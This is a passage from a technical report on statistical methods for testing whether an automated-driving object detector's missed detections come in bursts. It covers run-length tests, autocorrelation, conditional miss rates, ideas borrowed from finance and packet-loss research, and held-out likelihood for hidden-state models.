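The chi-squared test compares the observed and expected number of bursts of each length. It works with whole-number lengths, but its p-values become unreliable when expected counts are small, and a common rule is to have an expected count of at least five in each category. The chain predicts that only 2.6% of bursts last eight frames or more, so it takes about 190 bursts in total to expect five in that category. With fewer, the engineer has to merge the category with shorter bursts, which can hide the difference in the tail. The usual correction for fitted parameters is also invalid if the parameters were fitted to individual burst lengths instead of the grouped counts.

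A parametric bootstrap replaces the standard tables with simulation:

1. Fit the model to the observed bursts and record the largest gap between the two curves.
2. Simulate a new dataset of the same size from the fitted model.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated data and record the largest gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one.

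*A Markov model of land use dynamics* (2011) applies this method to a similar question, whether the time land stays in each type of use follows a geometric distribution. Its data are 43 sequences of 22 observations each.

The refitting in step 3 is essential. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008) show in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics* that skipping it can make the test reject far too rarely, and that a larger sample doesn't fix this. Statisticians call such a test conservative, but it makes a safety analysis less cautious because a wrong burst model can pass.

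When all bursts are complete, an exact test can replace the bootstrap. For bursts, the geometric fit given in *Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Distributions* (2020) reduces to the number of bursts divided by the total number of missed frames. Once those two totals are fixed, every way of dividing the misses among the bursts is equally likely under a geometric distribution, whatever its rate. An engineer can therefore generate random divisions and compare them with the real one without refitting anything. With censored bursts, the divisions are no longer equally likely, so the bootstrap is needed.

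Successive bursts from a hidden-state model are related, so simulating burst lengths one at a time is not enough. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) notes that when the parameters are fitted and the data are serially dependent, the correct p-value depends on both the parameters and the dependence. The engineer can simulate whole tracks of the same lengths as the recorded ones and extract the runs exactly as before, so that the simulated data have the model's own dependence and the same kind of censoring as the recordings.

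Held-out data also permit a stricter test, in which the engineer keeps the parameters estimated from the fitting drives. This tests the model's parameter values as well as its form, and step 3 needs no refitting. The estimates still have sampling error, which the engineer can account for by also simulating the fitting drives and re-estimating the parameters from each simulated set.

### A ready-made test from financial risk

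Banks face the same statistical problem with value-at-risk, a forecast of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. If the forecasts are right, violations (days when losses exceed the forecast) are independent, and the gaps between them follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 100 days. Clustered violations suggest that the risk model reacts too slowly to volatile markets.

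Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, fit a Weibull distribution to the gaps between violations. Its parameter $b$ controls how the chance of a violation changes with the time since the last one. At $b=1$ the chance is constant, and below 1 it falls with time, which produces more very short and very long gaps than a constant chance would. The test measures how much better the distribution fits when $b$ is free than when it is fixed at 1. Gaps cut off by the start or end of the record contribute only the probability of lasting at least that long. For p-values, they simulate 9,999 independent sequences and break ties at random, because the discrete data often produce identical test values.

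Christoffersen and Pelletier compared this Weibull test with one based on a first-order Markov chain, which checks only whether a violation today changes the chance of one tomorrow. In simulated markets where volatility changed gradually, they tested a risk model that adapts too slowly. With 1,250 days of data, a 5% violation rate and a 1% significance level, the Weibull test rejected the flawed model in 65.2% of trials and the Markov test in 29.8%. In a separate simulation study, Małecka also found that duration-based tests outperformed the Markov test. Volatility resembles the hidden state in perception, since both persist and change the event rate without being directly visible. But Christoffersen and Pelletier did not try violations that follow a first-order chain, and they suggest that comparison as further work.

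Applying the test to the gaps between misses can reject the independent-error model, but it cannot distinguish an observed chain from a hidden-state model, because in neither model do the gaps follow a geometric distribution. To test the chain, the engineer should apply the test separately to burst lengths and detection-run lengths, which both follow geometric distributions in a chain.

Two changes are necessary. A bank knows the violation rate that its forecast promises, whereas the rate at which bursts end usually comes from data, so the p-value requires a parametric bootstrap with refitting. The Weibull distribution is also continuous, which is a small flaw for gaps of 100 days but a serious one for bursts of one to three frames. Haas, in *Improved duration-based backtesting of value-at-risk*, replaces it with a discrete counterpart. A standard discrete form is

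$$\Pr(L>d)=q^{\,d^{\,b}},$$

where $L$ is the burst length and $q$ is the probability of lasting more than one frame. With $b=1$ this is the geometric distribution, and the worked example's hidden-state bursts would give a value below 1. Candelon, Colletaz and colleagues, in *Backtesting value-at-risk*, avoid choosing an alternative distribution and instead test whether several moments of the gaps agree with the geometric distribution.

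### What detector data show

The most direct measurements are old and come from detectors of the late 2010s. In 2019, Mao and colleagues measured how many frames passed between an object's appearance and its first detection, for 666 objects in 120 video clips. If a detector has the same chance of finding an object in every frame, these delays follow a geometric distribution. The histograms looked close to that, except that more objects than a geometric distribution predicts went undetected for over 100 frames.

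| Detector | Mean delay, frames | Delays over 100 frames | Expected if geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.8 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| R-FCN | 33.5 | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| R-FCN with deep feature flow | 43.3 | 14.3% | 10.2% |

The expected shares use the mean of all delays, which the longest delays raise. Treating delays over 100 frames as censored lowers the expected share for R-FCN to about 2.7%, so the observed share is nearly four times the expected share instead of twice.

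Many of the slowest detections involved tiny, blurred or heavily occluded objects. This fits a mixture of easy and hard objects at least as well as it fits a state that switches during a track. Mao and colleagues did not test whether the excess remains among objects of similar size and visibility. The delays they measured also end at the first detection, so they don't show how long a detector loses an object it has already found.

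The study shows that better accuracy can come with longer delays. Combining features from several frames raised R-FCN's mean average precision from 0.642 to 0.675, but it also raised the average delay, a combined score across several false-alarm levels, from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. The multi-frame detector's confidence built up slowly. A burst model fitted to one detector may therefore not fit a more accurate successor.

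Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, studied the shortest misses, single frames in which a detector's confidence dropped although it was high just before and after. Three detectors each had 264 to 367 such frames out of 8,140. Blur, occlusion, clutter and similar causes explained 60 to 70% of them. Another 20 to 30% occurred when a moving object passed from one of the detector's preset template boxes to the next. A change in training cut these template failures from 73 to 11 for one detector. A hidden-state model fitted to the original detector might have attributed these failures to the model's good state, but a training flaw unrelated to the length of bad spells caused them.

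Newer work reports persistence in forms that can't settle the question. In *Following the Flow*, Guo, Cai and Quan (2026) test detectors for event cameras, whose pixels respond individually to changes in brightness. For each target they record the longest interruption and the average length of unbroken detection. Their method made the longest interruptions shorter and more uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.28 for one older method. But these values are fractions of each target's time in view. An interruption of 0.2 could last two frames or 200, so readers can't compare it with a reaction margin or fit a geometric distribution to these values.

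Kaul and colleagues report that one detector, BEVFusion, missed a car directly ahead for 38 labelled frames in nuScenes. In Argoverse 2, a driving dataset labelled ten times a second, it missed another vehicle in its lane for about 16 seconds. These cases show that very long misses happen on standard benchmarks, but Kaul and colleagues chose them as illustrations and do not give a distribution of run lengths.

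A published burst length distribution may never have been checked against data. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* plots burst lengths simulated from its fitted chains, and for a single link those simulated lengths would be geometric regardless of the burst lengths on the actual radio link.

### Limits of nuScenes labels and matching rules

A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds and has two labels a second, so a track contains about 40 outcomes at most. At ten frames a second, one labelled miss between two detections could be a burst of anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. With a reaction margin of 0.8 seconds, the shortest of these bursts is harmless and the longest violates the requirement, but both appear as a run of one. A three-frame burst has a 40% chance of falling entirely between labels.

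The start or end of a scene can cut off a long burst. The 38 missed frames in Kaul and colleagues' example span about 19 seconds, nearly the whole scene, so we can't tell from the recording how much longer the detector would have missed the car. Adding more 20-second scenes improves the estimate for bursts up to that length but gives no information about longer ones. The sensors record more often than annotators label, so an engineer can run the detector on the unlabeled frames and interpolate the object's position. But interpolation doesn't reveal whether the object was briefly hidden, and the moments when it was hidden matter most for a burst model.

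The matching rule can create or break bursts by itself. Kaul and colleagues note that under their 2-metre limit, a report 2.1 metres away counts as a miss, though a real planner might cope with it. The log will contain a ten-frame burst of misses if a detector places a car 2.1 metres off for a whole second, or rapid flicker if the offset wavers around 2 metres. A generous limit can split a real burst in two, because a report of a neighbouring car can pass for a detection. Repeating the analysis with limits of 1, 2 and 4 metres shows how much the survival curve depends on the limit.

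Label errors have similar effects. If an annotator leaves a box in place after a pedestrian has disappeared behind a van, a detector that correctly reports nothing appears to be in a burst. A label that changes an object's identity cuts one burst into two censored ones. If 2% of the frames within bursts wrongly count as detections, 15% of eight-frame bursts and 25% of 14-frame bursts will be split or shortened.

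Such errors can change the result, because the comparison of tails depends on very few long bursts. In the worked example, the hidden-state model predicts that about 14 of 240 bursts will last eight frames or more, and the observed chain predicts six. An engineer can check that many against the video by hand, along with any pairs of shorter bursts separated by a one-frame detection, since each pair may be a single longer burst.

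## Checking autocorrelation and conditional error rates

A run-length check looks at each burst separately, and its verdict on long bursts depends on a handful of cases. Autocorrelation uses every pair of frames a fixed distance apart, so it can also reveal that the bursts themselves come in groups. It measures how much a miss in one frame raises the chance of a miss $k$ frames later:

$$\rho(k)=\frac{\Pr(\text{miss at } t+k \mid \text{miss at } t)-m}{1-m},$$

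where $m$ is the overall miss rate and $k$ is the lag. A value of 0 means that the earlier miss makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that another miss is certain.

### How autocorrelation decays in each model

Independent errors have zero autocorrelation at every lag. In an observed Markov chain, each extra frame shrinks the effect of the earlier miss by the same factor, so

$$\rho(k)=\rho(1)^k, \qquad \rho(1)=\frac{a-m}{1-m},$$

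where $a$ is again the probability that a miss is followed by another miss.

In the hidden-state model, two misses are independent once the state in each frame is known, so they are correlated only because the states are. If perception is in the bad state now, the chance that it is in the bad state $k$ frames later exceeds the long-run share by an amount proportional to $(1-p-r)^k$. Weighting this by the gap between the two miss rates gives

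$$\rho(k)=C\,(1-p-r)^k, \qquad C=\frac{p\,r\,(b-g)^2}{(p+r)^2\,m(1-m)}.$$

In the worked example, the miss rate is 5%, $C=0.64$, and $1-p-r=0.895$. The last column of the table is for the detector that never detects 2.9% of cars and misses the others at random.

| Lag | Time | Observed chain | Hidden-state | Some cars never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
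| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.004 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

One second after a miss, the chance of another miss is 25% in the hidden-state model and 5.4% in the chain, which is barely above the overall rate. On a logarithmic scale, the autocorrelation in both models is a straight line against lag, but the chain's line passes through 1 at lag zero and the hidden-state model's through 0.64. If $\rho(2)$ in the data exceeds $\rho(1)^2$ by more than sampling error can explain, one frame of memory isn't enough to model the misses.

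Autocorrelation also works better than run lengths when labels are sparse. At nuScenes's rate of two labels a second, the autocorrelation in the hidden-state example is 0.367 between neighbouring labels and 0.21 between labels one second apart. A chain fitted to the same labels would predict $0.367^2 \approx 0.135$ at one second. The difference is smaller than at ten frames a second, but an engineer can measure it without knowing when any burst began or ended.

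### Miss rates after different histories

A conditional error rate is the miss rate among frames that share the same recent history. With a history of two frames, there are four cases. In the table, the older frame comes first.

| Last two frames | Observed chain | Hidden-state |
|---|---|---|
| MM | 0.594 | 0.73 |
| DM | 0.594 | 0.40 |
| MD | 0.021 | 0.26 |
| DD | 0.021 | 0.016 |

The chain ignores the older of the two previous frames. In the hidden-state model, two misses in a row almost certainly indicate the bad state, while a miss after a detection may be an isolated error in the good state.

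The largest relative difference is in the MD row. Twenty MD histories, which take about 1,000 frames to collect, would be followed by about five misses in the hidden-state model and 0.4 in the chain. Labelling errors that split bursts can also raise the miss rate after MD. But if 2% of missed frames were wrongly counted as detections, the chain's rate would rise only from 2.1% to 3.7%, so errors on that scale couldn't explain a rate of 26%.

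Conditional rates also contain information that autocorrelation doesn't. The hidden-state model has four parameters, so the three numbers $C$, the miss rate and the decay factor can't determine them all. The three detectors below have the same 5% miss rate and identical autocorrelation at every lag.

| Time in bad state | Miss rate, good state | Miss rate, bad state | Miss rate after MM | Eight straight misses |
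|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.7% | 97% | 0.86 | 0.0125 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 81% | 0.73 | 0.0044 |
| 7% | 0.2% | 69% | 0.62 | 0.0017 |

For a controller that fails after eight straight misses, the probability of failure varies more than sevenfold across the three detectors. No autocorrelation plot would show this difference, but the miss rate after two misses distinguishes the detectors.

A model can match the error rates after every two-frame history and still get run lengths wrong. Krishnamachari and Gutierrez (2026), in *From Gaussian Fading to Gilbert-Elliott*, study a radio signal whose strength drifts as a correlated Gaussian process and which fails whenever its strength drops below a threshold. They fit a two-state chain to the resulting successes and failures. They call it a Gilbert-Elliott chain, but in this report's terms it is an observed chain because its state is visible. The fitted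 chain reproduces the one-step transition probabilities exactly, but it only approximates run lengths and probabilities over several steps because the thresholded signal has more than one step of memory.

To measure the mismatch, Krishnamachari and Gutierrez define the Markov gap, the largest change in the next outcome's probability when the outcome before last is known as well as the last one. In the worked example this gap is 0.24, from the MD row. In their simulations of a smoothly varying signal, with the threshold at its mean, the gap fell from 0.096 to 0.029 as the correlation time rose from 2 to 15 time slots. Over the same range, the total-variation distance between the true and predicted run-length distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) grew from 0.116 to 0.183. The distance grew because the runs became longer, so small errors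 at each step had more time to accumulate.

At a correlation time of eight slots, adding a second step of memory cut the distance from 0.196 to 0.085 for a jittery signal, but only from 0.175 to 0.143 for the smooth one. The simulations concern radio fading rather than perception, but a detector that reports an object whenever a slowly drifting confidence score passes a threshold would have the same structure, and a small Markov gap would be weak evidence about its long bursts.

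### What the standard independence tests can reject

The Wald–Wolfowitz runs test counts the runs of both kinds in a sequence. If $n_1$ misses and $n_0$ detections fall in random order, with $N=n_0+n_1$, the number of runs has mean and variance

$$\mu = 1+\frac{2n_0n_1}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{(\mu-1)(\mu-2)}{N-1}.$$

Clustered misses produce fewer runs than independent misses. The 20-frame log from the first section has seven runs, where independence would give 9.4 on average with a standard deviation of 1.8. The difference is 1.3 standard deviations, too small to reject independence. In 1,000 frames of the worked example with 50 misses, independence would give about 96 runs with a standard deviation of 3, and either model with memory would give about 41.

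Peter Christoffersen's independence test, which he proposed in 1998 for interval forecasts and which risk analysts also apply to value-at-risk, compares two fitted models instead. One has a single miss rate, and the other has separate rates after a detection and after a miss. Financial Risk Forecasting's *Testing the independence of violations, Section 8.3.2 p. 155-6* (2017), a textbook correction, gives the likelihood of the larger model. With 0 for a detection and 1 for a miss, it is

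$$L_1=(1-p_{01})^{v_{00}}\,p_{01}^{v_{01}}\,(1-p_{11})^{v_{10}}\,p_{11}^{v_{11}},$$

where $p_{01}$ and $p_{11}$ are the miss rates after a detection and after a miss, and $v_{ij}$ counts how often outcome $j$ follows outcome $i$. The test statistic is $2\ln(L_1/L_0)$, where $L_0$ is the likelihood with $p_{01}=p_{11}$. In a long sequence, independence gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The 20-frame log has $v_{00}=10$ and 3 for each of the other counts, so the fitted rates are 0.23 and 0.5 and the statistic is 1.3. Again the log is too short to reject independence.

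Both tests use only pairs of neighbouring frames. They can reject the independent-error model but not the observed chain, and the two models with memory in the worked example have the same expected counts. To test the chain, an engineer can fit a separate miss rate for each of the four two-frame histories and compare the likelihood with the chain's. The larger model has two more parameters, which raises the 5% threshold to 5.99. If the hidden-state example is true, the test statistic averages about 25 with 1,000 frames, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the MD histories. These histories are rare, so simulating from the fitted chain to get the p-value is safer than relying on the standard threshold.

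A rejection means the chain is too simple. It doesn't show that a two-state hidden model is right, because a chain with longer memory, a drifting signal or a mixture of different drives could also cause the rejection.

### Varying conditions that look like memory

Suppose an engineer pools equal numbers of frames from two sets of drives. In clear weather the detector misses 1% of frames, in bad weather it misses 9%, and within each drive the errors are independent. The pooled miss rate is 5%. After a miss, though, the frame probably comes from a bad-weather drive, and the chance of another miss is 8.2%. In general, the autocorrelation of pooled drives is

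$$\rho(k)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m_i)+\operatorname{E}[\,m_i(1-m_i)\,\rho_i(k)\,]}{m(1-m)},$$

where $m_i$ and $\rho_i(k)$ are the miss rate and autocorrelation within drive $i$. Here every $\rho_i(k)$ is zero and the variance is $0.04^2$, so the pooled autocorrelation is $0.0016/0.0475\approx0.034$. It has this value at every lag within a drive, although no drive has any memory.

A flat curve is a warning sign because real memory usually fades, but a decaying curve doesn't prove memory. Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic detector detects near obstacles far more often than distant ones, but its errors are independent given the distance. If its detection rate changes linearly between the three distances listed in the first section and the car approaches at 10 metres a second, the pooled autocorrelation at ten frames a second is about 0.19 at lag 1 and falls below 0.1 by lag 10.

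The order of outcomes helps distinguish error bursts from slow changes of this kind. If the miss rate stays constant over three frames, whatever its value, the sequences DMM and MDM are equally likely, because each contains two misses and one detection. The miss rate after DM must then equal the rate after MD. In the mixture of drives, both are 8.1%. In the hidden-state example they are 40% and 26%, and 10,000 frames would contain about 81 DMM sequences and 53 MDM sequences. Distance hardly changes in three frames, so it can't produce a gap of that size. However, the comparison is insensitive to bad states that last much longer than three frames, because the miss rate is then also nearly constant over the three frames.

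### Memory left after conditioning on distance, occlusion and object

A more general approach is to remove the effect of the known conditions and test what remains. The engineer fits a state-dependent independent model, which predicts a miss rate $\hat m_t$ for each held-out frame from distance, occlusion and similar quantities. With $x_t=1$ for a miss and 0 for a detection, the standardised residual is

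$$e_t=\frac{x_t-\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat m_t(1-\hat m_t)}}.$$

The engineer then averages the product $e_t\,e_{t+k}$ over pairs of frames in the same track. If the predicted rates are correct and errors are otherwise independent, the average is close to zero at every lag. A positive average means that either the errors have memory or the model is missing a variable, such as rain.

Adding the object to the list of conditions removes differences between objects, such as dark and light cars. The engineer can apply the runs test within each track, using that track's own number of misses, and then sum the shortfalls in runs and the variances across tracks. Where distance changes a lot, the engineer can divide each track into distance bins and treat each bin as a separate sequence. The residual method needs more care here, because subtracting each track's own miss rate also removes part of the memory.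 In 100-frame tracks from the worked example, this would roughly halve the autocorrelation at lag 10.

Conditioning on the object effectively removes cars missed in all their frames from the within-track runs test, because their outcomes have only one possible ordering. Yet these cars contribute most to the failure probability of a controller that fails after a long burst. A detector that never detects 2.9% of cars would pass this test and still be far more dangerous than one with independent errors and the same average miss rate.

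The right set of conditions therefore depends on which variables the safety analysis includes. Distance belongs in the set because it is a variable in the closed-loop model. If that model has no variable for a car's paint, the effect of paint has to stay in the error model as a hidden state that lasts for the whole encounter. An engineer who removes this effect before testing and then leaves it out of the simulation will underestimate how long misses last.

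*The missing link* assumes that errors caused by rain are independent from frame to frame and that errors caused by a car's reflective surface are not. The autocorrelation of the residuals could test both assumptions. Among rainy frames, it should be near zero once the model includes the rain. Among cars with reflective surfaces, it should stay high for the whole track unless the model also includes the surface.

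Splitting the data by condition soon leaves too few misses to test. The paper's case study separates crowded scenes, which make up 3.5% of the test set, from all others. Only 67 frames show a car ahead in a crowded scene, and the detector missed it in about three of them, which is too few to test whether errors in crowded scenes persist from frame to frame. Yet crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the final bound on 14 or more misses, using a miss rate of 11.0% after the allowance for sampling error.

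### Persistent misses in KITTI

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, added a hidden state to a tracker, the program that links detections over time. Each tracked vehicle has its own state, either detectable or not detectable, which changes according to a Markov chain. The detector can find a vehicle only while it is detectable, so $b=1$.

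In one example, a lidar detector found a distant car ahead, lost it for three frames and found it again. Motro and Ghosh attribute the loss to distance and to black surfaces that absorb the laser light. Suppose the tracker calculated a 99.9% probability that the car existed before the misses began. If misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames, three in a row reduce this probability to 11%. If detectability is instead 95% in the long run and changes with a half-life of one frame, the probability falls only to 87.5%. In this model, three misses straight after a detection have a probability of about 0.007, assuming that a detectable car is always found, compared with 0.000125 for independent errors.

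The tracker was tested on ten KITTI scenes kept out of the detectors' training data. The scenes contain 281 vehicles with 8,307 annotations. The score, MOTA, starts at 100 and falls with each missed vehicle, false report and confused identity.

| Detector | Persistent misses modelled | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, a deep lidar network | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| VoxelJones, a lightweight lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 |
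| MonoGRNet, a camera network, with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 |

The gains are small. For Point-RCNN, 0.2 points is about 17 errors among the 8,307 annotations, and Motro and Ghosh conclude that modelling persistent misses made no demonstrable difference for this detector. They suggest that few unexpected misses were left, because the tracker already accounted for occlusion and could use low-confidence detections. Modelling persistent false reports had a much larger effect. Without it, the score fell to 81.4 for Point-RCNN and 60.6 for VoxelJones.

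A tracking score is an indirect test of a burst model. A tracker that keeps lost vehicles for longer may score better even if its assumed persistence is wrong, and it may gain little even when misses do persist, if they rarely cause tracking errors. The paper doesn't report autocorrelation or miss rates conditioned on history. Both could be estimated from the recordings, since the average track has about 30 annotations, or three seconds at ten frames a second. In the worked example, the observed chain and the hidden-state model differ widely well before three seconds have passed.

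### Packet-loss traces

Internet researchers have run these comparisons on much longer records. In *Measurement and modelling of the temporal dependence in packet loss*, Yajnik, Moon and colleagues (1999) collected 128 hours of traces and kept the 76 hours in which the loss process looked steady. Of the 38 segments they analysed, the independent model was accurate for 7 and the two-state chain for 10. The other 21 needed a chain with at least two steps of memory. Losses stayed correlated for one second or less. No single model fitted every segment, even on one kind of system.

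Dwivedi's course slides, *Delay and Loss Modeling in Internet*, say the researchers estimated the chain's order from the lags at which autocorrelation was significant, which may have overstated the memory required. They used the limits $\pm1.96/\sqrt{n}$, which contain 95% of sample autocorrelations when the data are independent. But a chain with one step of memory has non-zero autocorrelation at every lag. A two-hour segment with a packet every 20 milliseconds contains 360,000 packets, so the limits are $\pm0.003$. The autocorrelation of the observed chain in the worked example would exceed these limits up to lag 10, so this rule would give the chain ten steps of memory instead of one. Comparing the likelihoods of chains with one and two steps of memory avoids this mistake.

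In *On the Constancy of Internet Path Properties*, Zhang, Duffield and colleagues tested whether the dependence between losses extends beyond individual bursts. They sent packets for an hour at a time in the winter of 1999–2000, at an average of ten a second, which is also a typical lidar frame rate. They used a Box–Ljung test, which combines the autocorrelations at several lags (here ten) into one statistic, and found that only 27% of the 1,903 traces with losses were consistent with independence. When they treated each group of consecutive losses as a single event and tested again, 64% were consistent with independence. In those traces, most of the dependence came from consecutive losses, as in an observed chain. In the remaining 36%, the bursts themselves were related, as they would be with a hidden state.

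Passing the test is weak evidence when a trace has few losses. About half of their traces lost at most 0.1% of packets, or about 36 an hour, and grouping the losses leaves even fewer events. *Measurement and interpretation of Internet packet loss* (Borella, 2000) reports similarly mixed results from a month of data from three pairs of computers. Most losses fell into relatively few bursts and showed dependence in most cases, but a model with dependence did not always fit well.

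An engineer can treat a detector log the same way, replacing each burst with a single event and testing whether the gaps between events are independent and geometric, as the observed chain predicts. In the hidden-state example they are not, because one bad spell often produces several bursts a frame or two apart.

The two larger studies dealt with changing conditions differently. Yajnik and colleagues discarded 52 of their 128 hours. Doing the same with driving data would remove moments a safety analysis needs, such as when rain starts or the car enters a tunnel. Zhang and colleagues instead divided each trace where its loss rate appeared to change. They warn that a process with constant parameters but strong correlation can look like one whose rate varies, and that one of their two change-point tests tends to find too many change-points. In a detector log, such a test could mark every long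 bad spell as a separate period with its own miss rate. The errors within each period might then look independent, and the engineer would have removed the memory being tested. Dividing the log by recorded weather, light or road type avoids this because those boundaries don't depend on the misses.

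## Held-out likelihood and the uncertainty from correlated frames

Run lengths and autocorrelation each test one feature of the misses, while held-out log-likelihood scores a model on the whole sequence of outcomes. The engineer fits each model on some drives, fixes its parameters and steps through the held-out drives one frame at a time. Before each frame, the model gives a probability of a miss, $q_t$, based on the outcomes so far. The loss for the frame, measured in nats, is $-\ln q_t$ if the detector misses the object and $-\ln(1-q_t)$ if it detects the object. When a miss occurs, the loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 50% and 3.9 nats if the model gave it 2%. The losses over a drive add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole sequence, so a lower total is better.

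### The forward algorithm

An independent-error model forecasts the same miss rate in every frame, and an observed chain has two forecasts, one after a detection and one after a miss. In a hidden-state model, the forecast depends on the entire history, but a single number summarises that history: $\beta_t$, the probability that perception is in the bad state at frame $t$, given all earlier outcomes. The forward algorithm starts from the long-run share of time in the bad state and repeats three steps:

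1. Forecast the miss probability, $q_t=(1-\beta_t)\,g+\beta_t\,b$, and record the loss.
2. Update the state probability with the outcome. It becomes $\beta_t'=\beta_t\,b/q_t$ after a miss and $\beta_t'=\beta_t(1-b)/(1-q_t)$ after a detection.
3. Move to the next frame, with $\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t'(1-r)+(1-\beta_t')\,p$.

This is the same matrix product as for consecutive misses, with $I-D$ in place of $D$ for each logged detection. The table applies it to a short sequence, using the parameters from the worked example.

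| Outcome | Independent forecast | Observed chain | Hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Miss | 5% | 59% | 59% |
| Detection | 5% | 59% | 73% |
| Miss | 5% | 2.1% | 46% |
| Total loss, nats | 9.04 | 8.26 | 5.59 |

The hidden-state model does slightly worse than the chain on the detection but gains 3.07 nats on the last miss, because one detection after two misses is weak evidence that the bad spell has ended.

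If the hidden-state example generated the data and each model has its best parameters, the expected loss per frame is about 0.199 nats for independent errors, 0.132 for the observed chain and at most 0.120 for the hidden-state model. Forecasting from only the two latest outcomes gives a loss of 0.120, and the forward algorithm uses all past outcomes, so it can't do worse on average. Over 10,000 frames, the chain's expected total loss is about 670 nats lower than the independent model's, and the hidden-state model's is at least 120 nats lower than the chain's.

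Suppose a state-dependent independent model has a distance bin with 200 fitting frames and no misses. If the engineer sets the bin's miss rate to zero, the first held-out miss there makes the loss infinite. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety case for BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. It estimates a failure probability as $(n_f+1)/(n+2)$ for $n_f$ failures in $n$ trials. This formula would give the bin a miss rate of about 0.5%, which keeps the loss finite.

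### Comparing models drive by drive

Some drives are harder to predict than others under every model. Comparing two models on the same drives removes most of this variation. Here are invented losses per frame for four held-out drives of equal length:

| Drive | Observed chain | Hidden-state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Low sun | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
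| Suburb | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Light rain | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| Mean | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.012 |

The mean difference has a standard error of 0.003. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give 0.037, twelve times as much, which is too large to detect the improvement. With only four drives, the 95% interval for the mean difference is wide, from about 0.002 to 0.022. If drives differ in length, the engineer can divide the total difference by the total number of frames and estimate the uncertainty by resampling drives.

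An engineer who repeatedly compares model changes on the same held-out drives, and keeps whichever ones happen to score well, gradually fits the model to those drives. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the development team's access to the held-out data.

### Testing for a second hidden state

A likelihood-ratio test compares models on the data used to fit them, where a model with extra parameters always fits at least as well as the simpler model it contains. The test therefore needs a threshold based on how much improvement chance alone would produce. Christoffersen's test compares independent errors with an observed chain, and its threshold of 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution. This threshold is valid because the data still determine both of the chain's miss rates when the two are equal.

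The same reasoning fails when we compare a model with one hidden state to a model with two. If both states have the same miss rate, the switching probabilities $p$ and $r$ don't affect the outcomes, so no amount of data can determine them. *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models* (2018) describes this problem for a general switching model, where a whole set of two-regime parameters reproduces the truth if there is only one regime. Outside such cases, *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines the parameters, except for the labels of the states.

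*Penalized estimate of the number of states in Gaussian linear AR* (2008) lists problems with the test. Some parameters disappear under the simpler model, the information matrix (which normally gives the precision of the estimates) is singular, and the statistic does not follow a chi-squared distribution. For hidden Markov models with too many states, the statistic is also unbounded, so with enough data it can exceed any fixed threshold even when the extra state does not exist.

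One replacement is a penalised likelihood, which subtracts an amount that grows with the number of parameters and the length of the data. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (Gassiat and Rousseau, 2012) gets a similar effect from Bayesian priors and derives an estimator that finds the right number of states as the data grow. An engineer can also use a parametric bootstrap, as with run lengths, but with both models refitted to each simulated dataset and the gain in likelihood recorded.

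The bootstrap also suits the comparison between an observed chain and a two-state hidden model. The chain is the special case where the probabilities are $g=0$ and $b=1$, at the edge of their permitted values, but the usual chi-squared threshold assumes that the simpler model lies in the interior. Held-out likelihood avoids these difficulties because extra parameters bring no automatic advantage on new drives.

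### Forecast residuals as a check of absolute fit

The model with the lowest loss among those compared may still be a poor one. In the worked example, the chain has a much lower loss than the independent model but still underestimates the probability of long bursts.

Statisticians check the absolute fit of hidden Markov models with pseudo-residuals. *An Introduction to Animal Movement Modeling with Hidden Markov Models using Stan* (2018) defines the forecast version for a continuous measurement $Y_t$, such as an animal's step length:

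$$u_t=\Pr(Y_t\le y_t \mid \text{earlier observations}), \qquad r_t=\Phi^{-1}(u_t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the model is right, the values of $r_t$ follow a standard normal distribution and have no autocorrelation. A miss or a detection has no continuous scale, so the engineer draws $u_t$ at random, between 0 and $1-q_t$ after a detection and between $1-q_t$ and 1 after a miss. A miss that the model forecast at 2% then gives a residual above 2.05.

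For misses, the normality check is weak. In the worked example, the observed chain would pass it exactly, because both its forecasts are correct on average. The fault appears only in the order of the residuals. The standardised residuals $e_t$, computed as before but with the chain's forecast in place of $\hat m_t$, have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.08. It is negative because the chain predicts too many misses after an isolated miss and too few after a stray detection. With 10,000 frames, uncorrelated residuals would give a value within about ±0.02 in 95% of cases.

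*Hidden Markov Models for Longitudinal Rating Data with Dynamic Response Styles* (2021) distinguishes these forecast residuals, which use only earlier observations, from full-conditional residuals, which also use later ones. Full-conditional residuals are better for diagnosing lack of fit, while forecast residuals are better for judging predictions.

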